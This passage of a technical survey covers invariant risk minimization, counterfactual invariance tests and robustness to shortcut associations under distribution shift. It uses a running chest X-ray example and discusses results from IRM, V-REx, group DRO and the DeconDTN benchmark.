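exp(−d × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

where d is the number of unstable dimensions and ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so no realistic data set would contain such an example. The gradient penalty is also close to zero. But in a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the unstable associations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

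The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that IRMv1 barely penalizes it, but not that training a neural network would produce it. On Colored MNIST, training produced a much better predictor. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the model can in effect memorize them. Data from hospitals with different scanners and protocols might overlap that little, but two years of data from one hospital probably would not.

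### The gap between IRMv1 and IRM

Even with unlimited data and enough environments, IRMv1 can select a predictor that full IRM would rule out. Kamath and colleagues show this in a problem with the same structure as the running example. The sign now agrees with the disease 90% of the time, and the marker agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the table, "Linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows, and the percentages are predicted chances of disease. The loss is half the squared error, with Y coded as −1 or +1.

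| Method | Sign and marker present | Only the sign present | Training loss | Loss when the marker agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 72% | 0.15–0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 98% | 65% | 0.15–0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on the marker more than ordinary training does. The reason is that, for this loss, a zero slope requires only

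E[f(X) × (f(X) − Y)] = 0

in each environment. Full IRM requires the prediction to be right on average for every value of φ(X), whereas this equation allows errors to cancel. Linear IRM overestimates the chance of disease when both sign and marker are present, underestimates it when only the sign is, and balances the two errors exactly in both environments. More environments do not help here if the marker agrees with the disease more than 72% of the time in all of them.

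All three predictors follow the sign, so they give the same yes-or-no answers, and the failure affects only their confidence. The failure was also milder in practice. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did worse when the network processed colour separately from the shape of the digit. IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST.

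### How much data IRM needs

Enforcing the constraint exactly is unwise with a finite sample, because chance makes the environments differ slightly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and changed their percentages by half a point or less, as sampling might. Linear IRM could then find only the trivial predictor, which ignores the input. A moderate λ avoids this because it allows small violations.

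Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the data requirements of IRM and ordinary training. The answer depends on why the environments differ:

- Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the average of Y given X does not. Both methods approach the same predictor and need a similar amount of data, so IRM has no advantage.
- With confounding or anti-causal features, ordinary training converges to a predictor that uses the shortcut, however much data it has. IRM approaches the right predictor in the linear and polynomial models they study.

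In the second case, getting within √ε of the right predictor takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. For polynomial models of degree p with n input dimensions, the number of environments must also grow in proportion to nᵖ.

An experiment compared IRM with ordinary training on four versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. The two methods performed similarly under covariate shift, and IRM did better on the other three versions. When the association between colour and label came from confounding alone, IRM's error was 45% and ordinary training's was 70%, but IRM was still only slightly better than guessing, which has an error of 50%.

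The causal graph matters here too. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images by looking at them, P(Y | X) is often stable, so ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. IRM can help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy.

### Other objectives and inferred environments

Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces IRM's gradient penalty. Its usual form, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the risk across environments:

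average of R_e(f) + λ × variance of R_e(f)

In the first two-hospital example, the sign rule is wrong 20% of the time at both hospitals, so the variance of its risk is zero. The marker rule is wrong 10% of the time at A and 20% at B, so its variance is positive. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes V-REx as more stable in practice than IRM. The weakness of V-REx is that equal risk is not the same as a stable relation. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the correct predictor has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the noise differs, and V-REx would penalize it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to V-REx.

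Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to the zero-slope equation, in which both E[f(X)Y] and E[f(X)²] can change between environments. They propose matching the average prediction for each label instead:

E[f(X) | Y = y, E = e] is the same for every e

This is close to the condition for the anti-causal graph, with E in place of Z and averages in place of whole distributions. A simplified version requires only that E[f(X)Y] be the same in every environment. For linear models, Huh and Baidya proved that this version removes every unstable feature if there are more environments than unstable dimensions and the environments are varied enough. Unlike Rosenfeld, they do not assume that the features are normally distributed, but they do assume that P(Y) is the same in every environment. In their image experiments, the method did much better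 than IRMv1 and came close to the best possible result.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes another repair to IRM, which Ahuja and colleagues introduced in 2021 for cases where the stable features completely determine the label. They added an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation can carry. This makes the representation less likely to keep a shortcut that adds no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide.

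A developer without a record of sources can try to infer the environments, as Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel proposed in 2021. Their method trains an ordinary model, divides the examples to make the IRM penalty on this model as large as possible, and then trains an invariant model on the resulting groups. If the ordinary model relies on the marker, the division separates cases where the marker matches the disease from cases where it does not. The chance of disease given the sign is 80% in both groups, so IRM keeps the sign. If the ordinary model relies on the sign instead, the method splits the data by whether the sign matches the disease and trains the final model to ignore it. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that splitting a data set by arbitrary variables can create spurious associations and destroy the stable relation.

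### Theory and benchmarks in 2026

IRM has done less well on benchmarks than its Colored MNIST results suggest. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, compared many methods in a benchmark suite called DomainBed. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the comparison showed that ordinary training was still the state of the art on many problems that require generalization to new environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, which deals with changes in the mix of data sources, cites a 2021 study of natural language inference by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM improved little on ordinary training. Its advantage also depended on the sample size and on how common and how strong the shortcut was. Cheng et al. wrote in June 2026 that IRM, V-REx and related methods had been designed mainly for classification, and that none had been adapted to text generation with LoRA, a technique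 that fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights.

Recent theory helps explain why the penalties behave so differently. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a small model that multiplies each feature by a product of two trained weights. For a single feature, the size of the trained product is

max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ measures how much its behaviour varies between environments, μ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), and m is the curvature of the loss. The penalty with strength λ₂ can remove a feature completely, while the one with strength λ₄ only shrinks it.

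Let μ = 0.1 and m = 1, and suppose a shortcut has a = 0.6 and γ = 1, while a stable feature has a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. Without a penalty, the model uses the shortcut more than the stable feature (0.5 against 0.4). The first type of penalty removes the shortcut at λ₂ = 3.5 and the stable feature only at λ₂ = 24, so any λ₂ between these values removes only the shortcut. The second type shrinks the shortcut to 0.11 at λ₄ = 3.5, but no value of λ₄ reduces it to zero.

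Matching average features across environments by MMD acts like the first type. V-REx acts mainly like the second type, and so does IRMv1 for weak shortcuts. But IRMv1 has additional terms that can make reliance on a feature rise and fall as λ grows, then drop sharply. Wang and colleagues observed these patterns in the small model and in simple neural networks. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties damaged the stable features earlier. The formula assumes that γ is known, but Wang and colleagues note that a finite number of environments does not determine γ without further causal assumptions.

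Choosing environments therefore remains a matter of judgement. Lopez-Paz, who still defends invariance as a principle for learning, agrees with the philosopher Federica Russo that there is no "golden recipe" for it. For a hospital network, the most useful environments are those across which the developer has reason to expect the shortcut to vary but the disease to look the same, such as the periods before and after a change of scanner. A developer who can identify the shortcut well enough to choose such environments may be safer labelling Z for some of the images and using a penalty from the previous section.

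## Check whether the trained model is invariant

A trained model can still depend on Z even if its penalty is close to zero or its classifier is optimal in every environment. The speck predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet its prediction flips for every patient when Z changes. The analyst therefore needs to know how far from invariance a predictor can be while satisfying the signature, and which further checks would detect the dependence on Z.

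### Four types of patient

Fawkes and Evans work through the simplest case, in which Z and the prediction are both binary and nothing confounds them. Each patient then belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Prediction if Z = 0 | Prediction if Z = 1 | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| always healthy | healthy | healthy | λ |
| always diseased | diseased | diseased | 1 − 2p + λ |
| follows Z | healthy | diseased | p − λ |
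| reverses Z | diseased | healthy | p − λ |

Here p is the share of "healthy" predictions, which is the same in both groups because the signature, f(X) ⊥ Z, holds. The data determine p but not λ, which can lie anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p.

Let p = 0.5. If λ = 0.5, half of the patients always get "healthy", the other half always get "diseased", and Z never matters. If λ = 0, changing Z would change every patient's prediction. If λ = 0.25, it would change half of them. In all three cases, we would observe 50% "diseased" predictions in each group, so more data would not distinguish the cases. Patients whose predictions follow Z are as common as those whose predictions reverse it, so their changes cancel in the group totals. Assuming faithfulness would rule out exact cancellation, but we cannot confirm that assumption from these data.

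Fewer predictions can change with Z when the model gives most patients the same answer. If it flags a share p of each group, the share of answers that change is at most twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a model that flags 3% of each group could change its answer for no more than 6% of patients. In the running example, a predictor that flags 80% of the sick in both groups could still change its answer for 40% of them: 60% are always flagged, 20% are flagged only if Z = 1, and 20% are flagged only if Z = 0. This limit comes from how often the predictor flags patients, not from the independence condition.

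Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the gap hardly matters, because a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva replies that their proof constructs a variable from the predictions and then treats it as a real cause. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, there is a causal model that fits the data but in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. The model with λ = 0 is an example, so Silva is right on this point.

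### General results and their scope

The problem remains in models with more variables. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a yes-or-no predictor, no set of independence conditions guarantees that any minimum share of predictions would stay the same. Their proof adds independently generated variables to the binary example. Every independence condition then holds, but the share of unchanged predictions can still be anything from 0% to 100%.

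A second result is that in almost all discrete causal models (all but a set of measure zero), only functions of variables that Z does not affect are invariant. The proof relies on the share of unchanged predictions being a polynomial in the model's probabilities. Such a polynomial equals 1 either everywhere or almost nowhere. If a predictor f uses a variable that Z affects, the polynomial cannot equal 1 everywhere, because in some model Z switches that variable between two values that f treats differently.

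The earlier example with even and odd numbers is one of these exceptions, but only because Z never turns an even X into an odd one. If Z did so in one case in a thousand, the predictor would no longer be exactly invariant.

If Z affects every input, only constant predictors remain. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, since many researchers think that race or sex influences almost everything in a person's record. In Kusner and colleagues' example, the fair insurer avoids this problem by subtracting the effect of race from the preference for red cars. The subtraction is exact only if race shifts the preference by the same amount for everyone.

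The second result covers discrete models and exact invariance, so it does not rule out a predictor that changes its prediction for one patient in a million. It also depends on how the analyst divides the input. If the whole X-ray counts as one variable, the hospital affects it and only constant predictors are invariant. If the sign and the marker are separate variables, the sign rule is invariant too. An analyst may know that a metal token cannot alter a lung, but drawing models at random does not use that knowledge. The result is a good reason not to rely on effects cancelling by chance, but it does not show that useful invariant predictors are rare in practice. The first result is harder to avoid because it also applies to approximate invariance.

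Veitch and colleagues had acknowledged the gap two years earlier. They noted that the signature can hold by accident if some values of Z never occur in the training data, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and X, but they still call it "in some sense the closest proxy" that observational data allow. This is compatible with the results of Fawkes and Evans, because the closest available proxy can still be a poor one.

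If S is a valid adjustment set, passing the check does guarantee invariance for groups. Fawkes and Evans show that f(X) ⊥ Z | S is then equivalent to distributional invariance given S. In the running example, changing Z for all sick patients would not change the share of them flagged as diseased. Quinzan and colleagues extend this guarantee to groups defined by further variables W, but they require the stricter condition that the prediction be independent of both Z and W given S. They also assume a known graph and mechanisms in which different noise values always produce different outcomes.

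### Five rules under three tests

Fawkes and Evans consider what observed data can show, but an auditor can also run the model on new inputs. The table applies three tests to rules from the running example. For the last column, the auditor changes how often Y equals Z in the test data while keeping half of the patients sick.

| Rule | Equalized odds | Predictions that change when the marker is added or removed | Accuracy if Y equals Z in 90%, 50% and 10% of cases |
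|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | met | 0% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Follow the marker | violated | 100% | 90%, 50%, 10% |
| Equal shares | violated | 32% | 57%, 70%, 83% |
| Follow the sign if the marker is present, otherwise toss a coin | violated | 50% | 65%, 65%, 65% |
| Speck predictor | met | 100% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Only the sign rule passes all three tests. The coin rule has stable accuracy even though it treats the groups differently, and the speck predictor fails only the test that edits the marker.

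### Test independence

The auditor first tests the signature on data not used in training. If the graph is right, a clear failure rules out invariance. For college admissions without confounding, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that a valid test of demographic parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness. But the paper warns of Simpson's paradox, in which a gap between groups disappears or reverses within subgroups, as it did at Berkeley. An analyst who considers the influence of department choice fair should compare applicants within departments, provided nothing else links department and admission.

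A model may pass this test only because the sample is too small to detect a gap. In 1,000 images from the running example, about 50 show sick patients without the marker. If the model detects 80% of sick patients both with and without the marker, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates is about ±12 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. The auditor should report this interval as well as whether the model passed.

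Using several adjustment sets makes the test stricter. The speck appears at random, so Y and the speck together also form a valid set, and an invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, speck. Among patients with a speck, the speck predictor returns "diseased" exactly when the marker is absent, so it fails this condition. The test can use only recorded variables, and each extra variable leaves fewer patients in each comparison.

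### Edit the inputs

Next, the auditor runs stress tests, which compare the model's predictions on each original input and an edited version of it. A single changed prediction disproves exact invariance if the edit is accurate. When no prediction changes, the evidence for invariance is stronger if more pairs were tested. If the prediction stays the same in all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change in fewer than 1% of similar pairs.

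An invariant model may fail the test if the edit is inaccurate, for example if erasing the marker also blurs the sign. An edit that leaves other traces of Z may also let a model that uses them pass. The network that Zech and colleagues trained could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so erasing only the metal token would prove little.

Language models make it easy to edit text, but they often change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how this creates a false effect. They tested a model that scores text quality, and let Z be whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change the start and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered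 it. The false effect grew with the number of typos.

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting every text twice, first to change Z and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites. Neither rewrite contains the typos, and in this example both scored −5.6. Across the data set, the estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. They prove that the method gives the right average effect if the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if the effect of those changes on the score does not depend on Z or on anything else in the text.

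A predictor can have an average effect of zero without being invariant. The speck predictor does, because equal numbers of patients switch each way. An auditor therefore also has to count individual changes, and random rewriting errors do not cancel in that count. The original text and the second rewrite can serve as a control because they have the same Z, so any difference between their scores comes from the rewriter. In the typo example, this difference is 2.0, which is a reason not to trust a comparison with the original.

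Someone still has to read the rewrites. In one example, the first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend", which did not restore the original meaning. The scores barely changed, so the control would not have detected this error. Reber and colleagues concede that the quality of a rewrite has no ground truth and is a subjective judgement. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since they rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about $60.

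### Change the association

For the third test, the auditor builds test sets in which Y and Z are associated to different degrees but the share of sick patients stays the same. If the sets come from one source and half of the patients are sick, let q be the share of cases in which Y equals Z:

accuracy = q × (accuracy where Y = Z) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where Y ≠ Z)

Each accuracy on the right is the average of the accuracies for sick and healthy patients. These two averages determine the result for every q, so the auditor does not need many test sets. It is better to report accuracy for all four combinations of Y and Z, which would also expose the coin rule.

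If accuracy varies with q in the anti-causal graph, the predictor violates equalized odds and so is not invariant. The same variation is harder to interpret in the causal direction with confounding. Veitch and colleagues point out that the relation between Y and the part of X that Z does not affect can itself change with the confounder, so even an invariant predictor could become less accurate.

If the model passes, its average accuracy is stable when this one association changes, which may be what a hospital most wants to know. Testing on data from a new hospital is broader, but accuracy could fall there for more reasons, such as different patients or labelling.

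### Can data identify the counterfactual inputs?

Of the three tests, only editing examines the counterfactual itself, and it depends on someone's guess about X(z'). Ideally, the auditor would learn X(z') from data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, show why this is difficult even when the graph is known and there is no confounding. In their example, U is a random number between 0 and 1. Let Z be the hospital and X the brightness of an image:

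Shift model: X = U if Z = 1, and X = U − 1 if Z = 0
Mirror model: X = U if Z = 1, and X = −U if Z = 0

Both models produce the same data, with brightness spread evenly from −1 to 0 at hospital 0 and from 0 to 1 at hospital 1. An image with brightness −0.9 at hospital 0 would have had brightness 0.1 at hospital 1 under the shift model and 0.9 under the mirror model. If f returns "diseased" for the brighter half of each hospital's images, changing the hospital would never change its prediction under the shift model and would always change it under the mirror model. These are the two extremes that Fawkes and Evans found for p = 0.5.

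One remedy is to assume that X always increases with U, or always decreases, whatever Z is. This excludes the mirror model and preserves ranks, so a patient with the tenth-brightest image in a hundred at one hospital would have the tenth-brightest at the other. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah show in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) that data from a single environment identify the counterfactuals if this assumption holds, the graph is known and there is no confounding.

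An image has many sources of variation, not just one U. For this case, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the data do not identify the counterfactuals without further assumptions. They also give a way to estimate the worst-case error of a generative model's counterfactuals. An auditor who uses such a model to make edits should report this error. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives conditions under which a unique rank-preserving map exists for high-dimensional outcomes. If Z is the hospital itself, the auditor may not need to recover every hidden causal variable. *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals For Invertible Latent Causal Models* (2023) shows that estimating what a sample would have looked like in another environment is easier than recovering the hidden causal variables.

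### What extra environments add

Data from a second environment can sometimes distinguish models that fit the first equally well. Suppose a year later U exceeds 0.5 for 70% of patients at both hospitals, while the scanners work as before. Under the shift model, 70% of the images at each hospital fall in the upper half of that hospital's range. Under the mirror model, the share is 70% at hospital 1 but 30% at hospital 0.

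In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove a general result of this kind. They assume that each measured variable V₁, ..., V_d depends on its direct causes and its own noise term, and that the mechanisms are the same in every environment but the noise distributions differ. One base environment and two others are then enough to identify the causal graph and every counterfactual, however many variables there are.

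Their method compares how the log of the probability density changes with each variable:

R_i = (∂ log p⁰/∂v_i − ∂ log p¹/∂v_i) / (∂ log p⁰/∂v_i − ∂ log p²/∂v_i)

Here p⁰ is the density in the base environment, and p¹ and p² are the densities in the other two. If V_i affects no other variable, the mechanism cancels out of the ratio. R_i then depends only on V_i's own noise, so it is independent of all the other variables. If V_i does affect another variable, R_i also depends on that variable's noise and is no longer independent of all the others. The method finds a variable with no effects, removes it and repeats until all the variables are in causal order.

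The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The variables are continuous, and the graph has no loops.
- There are no hidden common causes and no selection.
- The mechanisms are smooth and invertible, so the variables reveal the exact value of every noise term.
- Every noise term changes its distribution across the environments, and the changes are sufficiently varied.
- Faithfulness holds.

The X-ray problem violates several of these assumptions. Z is binary, and its association with Y comes from the confounding or selection that the theorem excludes. The theorem also applies to measured variables, but an image provides only pixels.

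Even where the assumptions hold, the environments contribute less to the counterfactuals than they appear to in the theorem. The proof uses them only to establish the causal order. Deriving counterfactuals from that order relies on independent noise, invertibility and a connected range of values, which together ensure that the mechanisms preserve ranks. An auditor who already knows the graph would therefore gain little from the extra environments. Montagna and Locatello urge caution about assuming a graph without loops or hidden common causes, because the result depends mostly on these assumptions.

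Assuming invertibility also rules out the problem Silva raised about test scores. If one noise term fixes a person's score in both groups, each potential score determines the other, and their correlation cannot be 0.5. Adding environments therefore helps only if the analyst assumes a single noise term, which no experiment can confirm.

The experiments tested only whether the method recovers the causal order, so they leave the question open. On synthetic data with 3,000 observations per environment, the average error was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with 20, where 0 is perfect and random ordering gives about 0.5. The theorem could help an auditor construct counterfactual inputs when the data are a few continuous measurements with well-understood causes, such as blood tests. For images and text, carefully checked edits are still better evidence.

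## Predict how the model behaves when the data change

A hospital that is about to use a diagnostic model wants to know how accurate it will be on its own patients. No theory can answer this for every possible difference between two hospitals, so Veitch and colleagues consider one kind of difference. They call two distributions P and Q causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph, P(Y) = Q(Y), and

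P(X, Y, Z) = ∫ P(X, Y, Z | u, S = 1) dP̃(u)
Q(X, Y, Z) = ∫ P(X, Y, Z | u, S̃ = 1) dQ̃(u)

Here u is a value of the hidden common cause of Y and Z, and P̃ and Q̃ are its distributions in the two settings. S = 1 means that a case meets the first rule for entering the data, and S̃ = 1 means that it meets the second. For example, book reviews might be rare in training and common in use, or a developer might train on frequently reviewed films and apply the model to all films. The association between Y and Z can weaken, disappear or reverse, but the way disease produces a shadow on the lung stays the same.

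The label rate has to stay fixed because it affects accuracy even when the model uses no shortcut. A model that detects 80% of the sick and clears 60% of the healthy is right 70% of the time if half the patients are sick, but 62% if a tenth are.

In the running example, the ordinary predictor's yes-or-no answers follow the marker, so their accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and then to 10% as the association vanishes and then reverses. The sign rule's accuracy stays at 80%. The table gives each predictor's log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the true label. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of disease has a log loss of 0.69.

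| Share of cases where Y equals Z | Log loss, ordinary predictor | Log loss, sign only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.51 | 0.50 |

Once the association vanishes, the ordinary predictor does worse than one that ignores the image, because it is confidently wrong about many patients.

Learning a shortcut does not always lead to failure, however. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives exact thresholds for a classifier with one stable feature and one shortcut. With labels and features coded as −1 and +1, the sign has a correlation of 0.6 with disease and the marker has a correlation of 0.8. Training selects the shortcut when its correlation is the higher of the two. If the marker's correlation in a new setting is ρ, following the marker instead of the sign changes the error rate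 by

(0.6 − ρ) / 2

This is 30 percentage points when ρ = 0, 70 points when ρ = −0.8, and −5 points when ρ = 0.7, where the shortcut still helps. Li also shows that if the stable feature is perfect, a regularized classifier gives the shortcut some weight but never makes a mistake because of it. To predict failure, an analyst therefore needs to know both what the model has learned and how far the association is likely to move.

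### Why equalized odds keeps the risk constant

For the anti-causal graph, Makar and D'Amour prove in a few lines that a predictor with equalized odds has the same risk however the association changes. Let R_zy be the expected loss among patients with Z = z and Y = y. The process by which Y and Z produce the image is fixed, so R_zy is the same in every distribution of the family. The overall risk is

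R = Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(Z = 0 | Y = y) R_0y + P(Z = 1 | Y = y) R_1y]

Under equalized odds, the predictions for a given label do not depend on the group, so R_0y = R_1y. The two weights in the brackets add up to 1, so the bracketed sum equals this common value whatever the weights are. P(Y) is also fixed, so R is constant.

The formula also shows what happens when equalized odds holds only approximately. The risk can vary by at most

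Σ_y P(Y = y) × |R_0y − R_1y|

If half of the patients are sick and the error rates of the two groups differ by 4 percentage points among the sick and 2 among the healthy, accuracy can vary by at most 3 points. A hospital can calculate this limit before it has any data from the new setting.

### When the best invariant predictor stays the best

A constant risk can still be a high one, as with the speck predictor, which is always wrong half the time. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask when the most accurate invariant predictor in training is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new, causally compatible setting. An invariant predictor can use only X₀, the part of the input that Z does not affect. For squared error and log loss, the best one is the average of Y given X₀, so the question is whether this average stays the same. They prove that it does under any one of these conditions:

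- The graph is anti-causal.
- The graph is causal, the association comes from selection alone, and it is purely spurious.
- The graph is causal, the association comes from confounding alone, it is purely spurious, and the effects of X₀ and the confounder add up: Y = g(X₀) + h(U) + noise.

In the anti-causal case, the proof uses Bayes' rule, by which P(Y | X₀) is proportional to P(X₀ | Y)P(Y). Causal compatibility fixes P(Y). It also leaves P(X₀ | Y) unchanged, because once Y is known, X₀ depends on neither the confounder nor selection. The same argument covers selection in the causal direction. For confounding, X₀ is independent of U, so

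E[Y | X₀] = g(X₀) + E[h(U)]

A different mix of U could change the last term, but the fixed label rate rules that out.

Without additivity, the relation between X₀ and Y can change between settings. Suppose that comparing a product with a rival raises the chance of a "helpful" label from 20% to 80% for book reviews, while clothing reviews have a 50% chance of that label whatever they contain. If 90% of the training reviews are about books, a comparison raises the overall chance from 23% to 77%. If only 10% of the reviews in a new setting are about books, it raises the chance from 47% to 53%. A predictor that uses only comparisons is invariant to sentiment, but it would be far too confident in the new setting.

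### The worst case, and information that invariance discards

A second theorem compares the best invariant predictor with all predictors, including those that use Z. The minimax predictor is the one with the lowest worst-case risk across the causally compatible distributions. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is minimax if the conditions of the first theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap. Overlap means that every value of Z occurs with more than one label. The X-rays of Zhang and colleagues lack overlap because the beam direction determined the label.

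A predictor that gains from Z in training gains on certain combinations of Y and Z. The idea of the proof is that a different selection rule could keep the same values of Z but with the opposite labels, which turns the gain into a loss. In the running example, this rule keeps only patients for whom Y differs from Z. The ordinary predictor's log loss then rises to 1.67, while the sign predictor's stays at 0.50.

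When the association is not purely spurious, invariance can discard information that is useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give the case where X = 1 only if both Y and Z are 1. Suppose a new scanner (Z = 1) shows a certain shadow (X = 1) in every sick patient (Y = 1) and no healthy ones, while an old scanner never shows it. The shadow then proves disease at any hospital. But the old scanner would not have shown it, so a predictor invariant to the scanner must ignore it. If the image contains nothing else, the invariant predictor gives every patient the same probability. Predicting 100% when the shadow appears and the base rate otherwise would give a lower log loss wherever the new scanner images any sick patients.

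*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a similar loss for methods that keep only variables with a stable relation to the outcome. In its simulation, the outcome has one observed cause and one hidden cause, and a third variable is a proxy for the hidden cause. Whether the proxy helps depends on the type of shift. When the average of the hidden cause varied across training environments, no set of variables had a stable relation to the outcome, so the method predicted the overall average. This was worse in every environment than using the observed cause alone. The method also ended up predicting the overall average in a study of bike-sharing data.

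### The 2021 shift tests

Veitch and colleagues tested their predictions on the two Amazon review tasks described earlier, with sentiment as Z. They trained BERT on data in which Y equalled Z in 30% of cases, then tested it on label-balanced sets in which that share differed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association reversed. In the causal task, predicting helpfulness, it was below chance when Y equalled Z in 80% of cases. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal graph gave the most stable accuracy, though it made the model slightly less accurate on data like the training set.

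The causal task is an imperfect test because its labels may not satisfy the additive condition. To change the association, the researchers moved the vote thresholds for "helpful", so a review with the same text and votes could have different labels in different test sets.

They also used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. Z was whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "not", which is much more common in contradictions. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. Here they measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the combinations of Y and Z. The conditional penalty raised it substantially and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so its worst-group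 accuracy was zero.

### Optimizing for the worst group

Worst-group accuracy sets a floor under accuracy on any mixture of the groups. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains for it directly:

minimize over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g]

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses one group for each combination of Y and Z. In the running example, the marker rule is wrong about every patient in the two rare groups, whereas the sign rule is wrong about 20% of patients in each group, so group DRO selects the sign rule. Group DRO needs no causal graph, and its mixtures include changes in the label rate, which causal compatibility excludes. But it assumes that the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. This is reasonable for the anti-causal graph but can fail in the causal direction,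 where a change in the confounder can change which texts occur with a given Y and Z.

Large networks created another problem because they could fit every training example, which made the loss close to zero in all groups and left group DRO almost nothing to improve. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, against 65.7% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training early, before the model could memorize the rare groups, and group DRO reached 77.7%, against 66.0% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, their dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the figures with early stopping were 86.0% and 6.7%. The smallest group in Waterbirds had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

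Group DRO is still in use. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies it as the last step, after training on images with generated backgrounds, and reports 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### The DeconDTN benchmark

*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, published in May 2026, provides a broader test by applying nineteen algorithms to six text datasets, using BERT throughout. It simulates "provenance shift", a change in the association between the label and the source of the data. Three of the datasets combine data from different sources, and in the other three an attribute such as sex takes the place of the source.

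The researchers subsampled each dataset so that half of the cases had Y = 1 and half had Z = 1. In training, Y was 1 in about 20% of cases with Z = 1 and 80% of cases with Z = 0. The main test set reversed these rates. A model that predicted Y only from the source would therefore be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test. For each algorithm, the researchers tried 16 random settings, chose one using validation data with the training association, and repeated the run with five random seeds.

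Their measure is also called worst-group accuracy, but the groups must be the two values of Z rather than the four combinations of Y and Z, because the reported values change with the association between Y and Z. Accuracy within a combination would not change. The table gives results on the reversed test set for some of the algorithms. Downsampling discards examples until Y and Z are independent. LISA trains on blends of two examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels.

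| Dataset | Y | Z | Ordinary | Downsampling | LISA | IRM | MMD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | drug abuse in clinical notes | institution | 83% | 87% | 87% | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| MIMIC-Location | death in hospital | route of admission | 37% | 47% | 42% | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| HateSpeech | hate speech | source of the text | 51% | 61% | 56% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | death in hospital | sex | 28% | 51% | 47% | 31% | 34% | 28% |
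| MultiNLI | no entailment | fiction or not | 36% | 63% | 64% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Civilcomments | toxic comment | mention of Black people | 51% | 72% | 67% | 54% | 52% | 52% |

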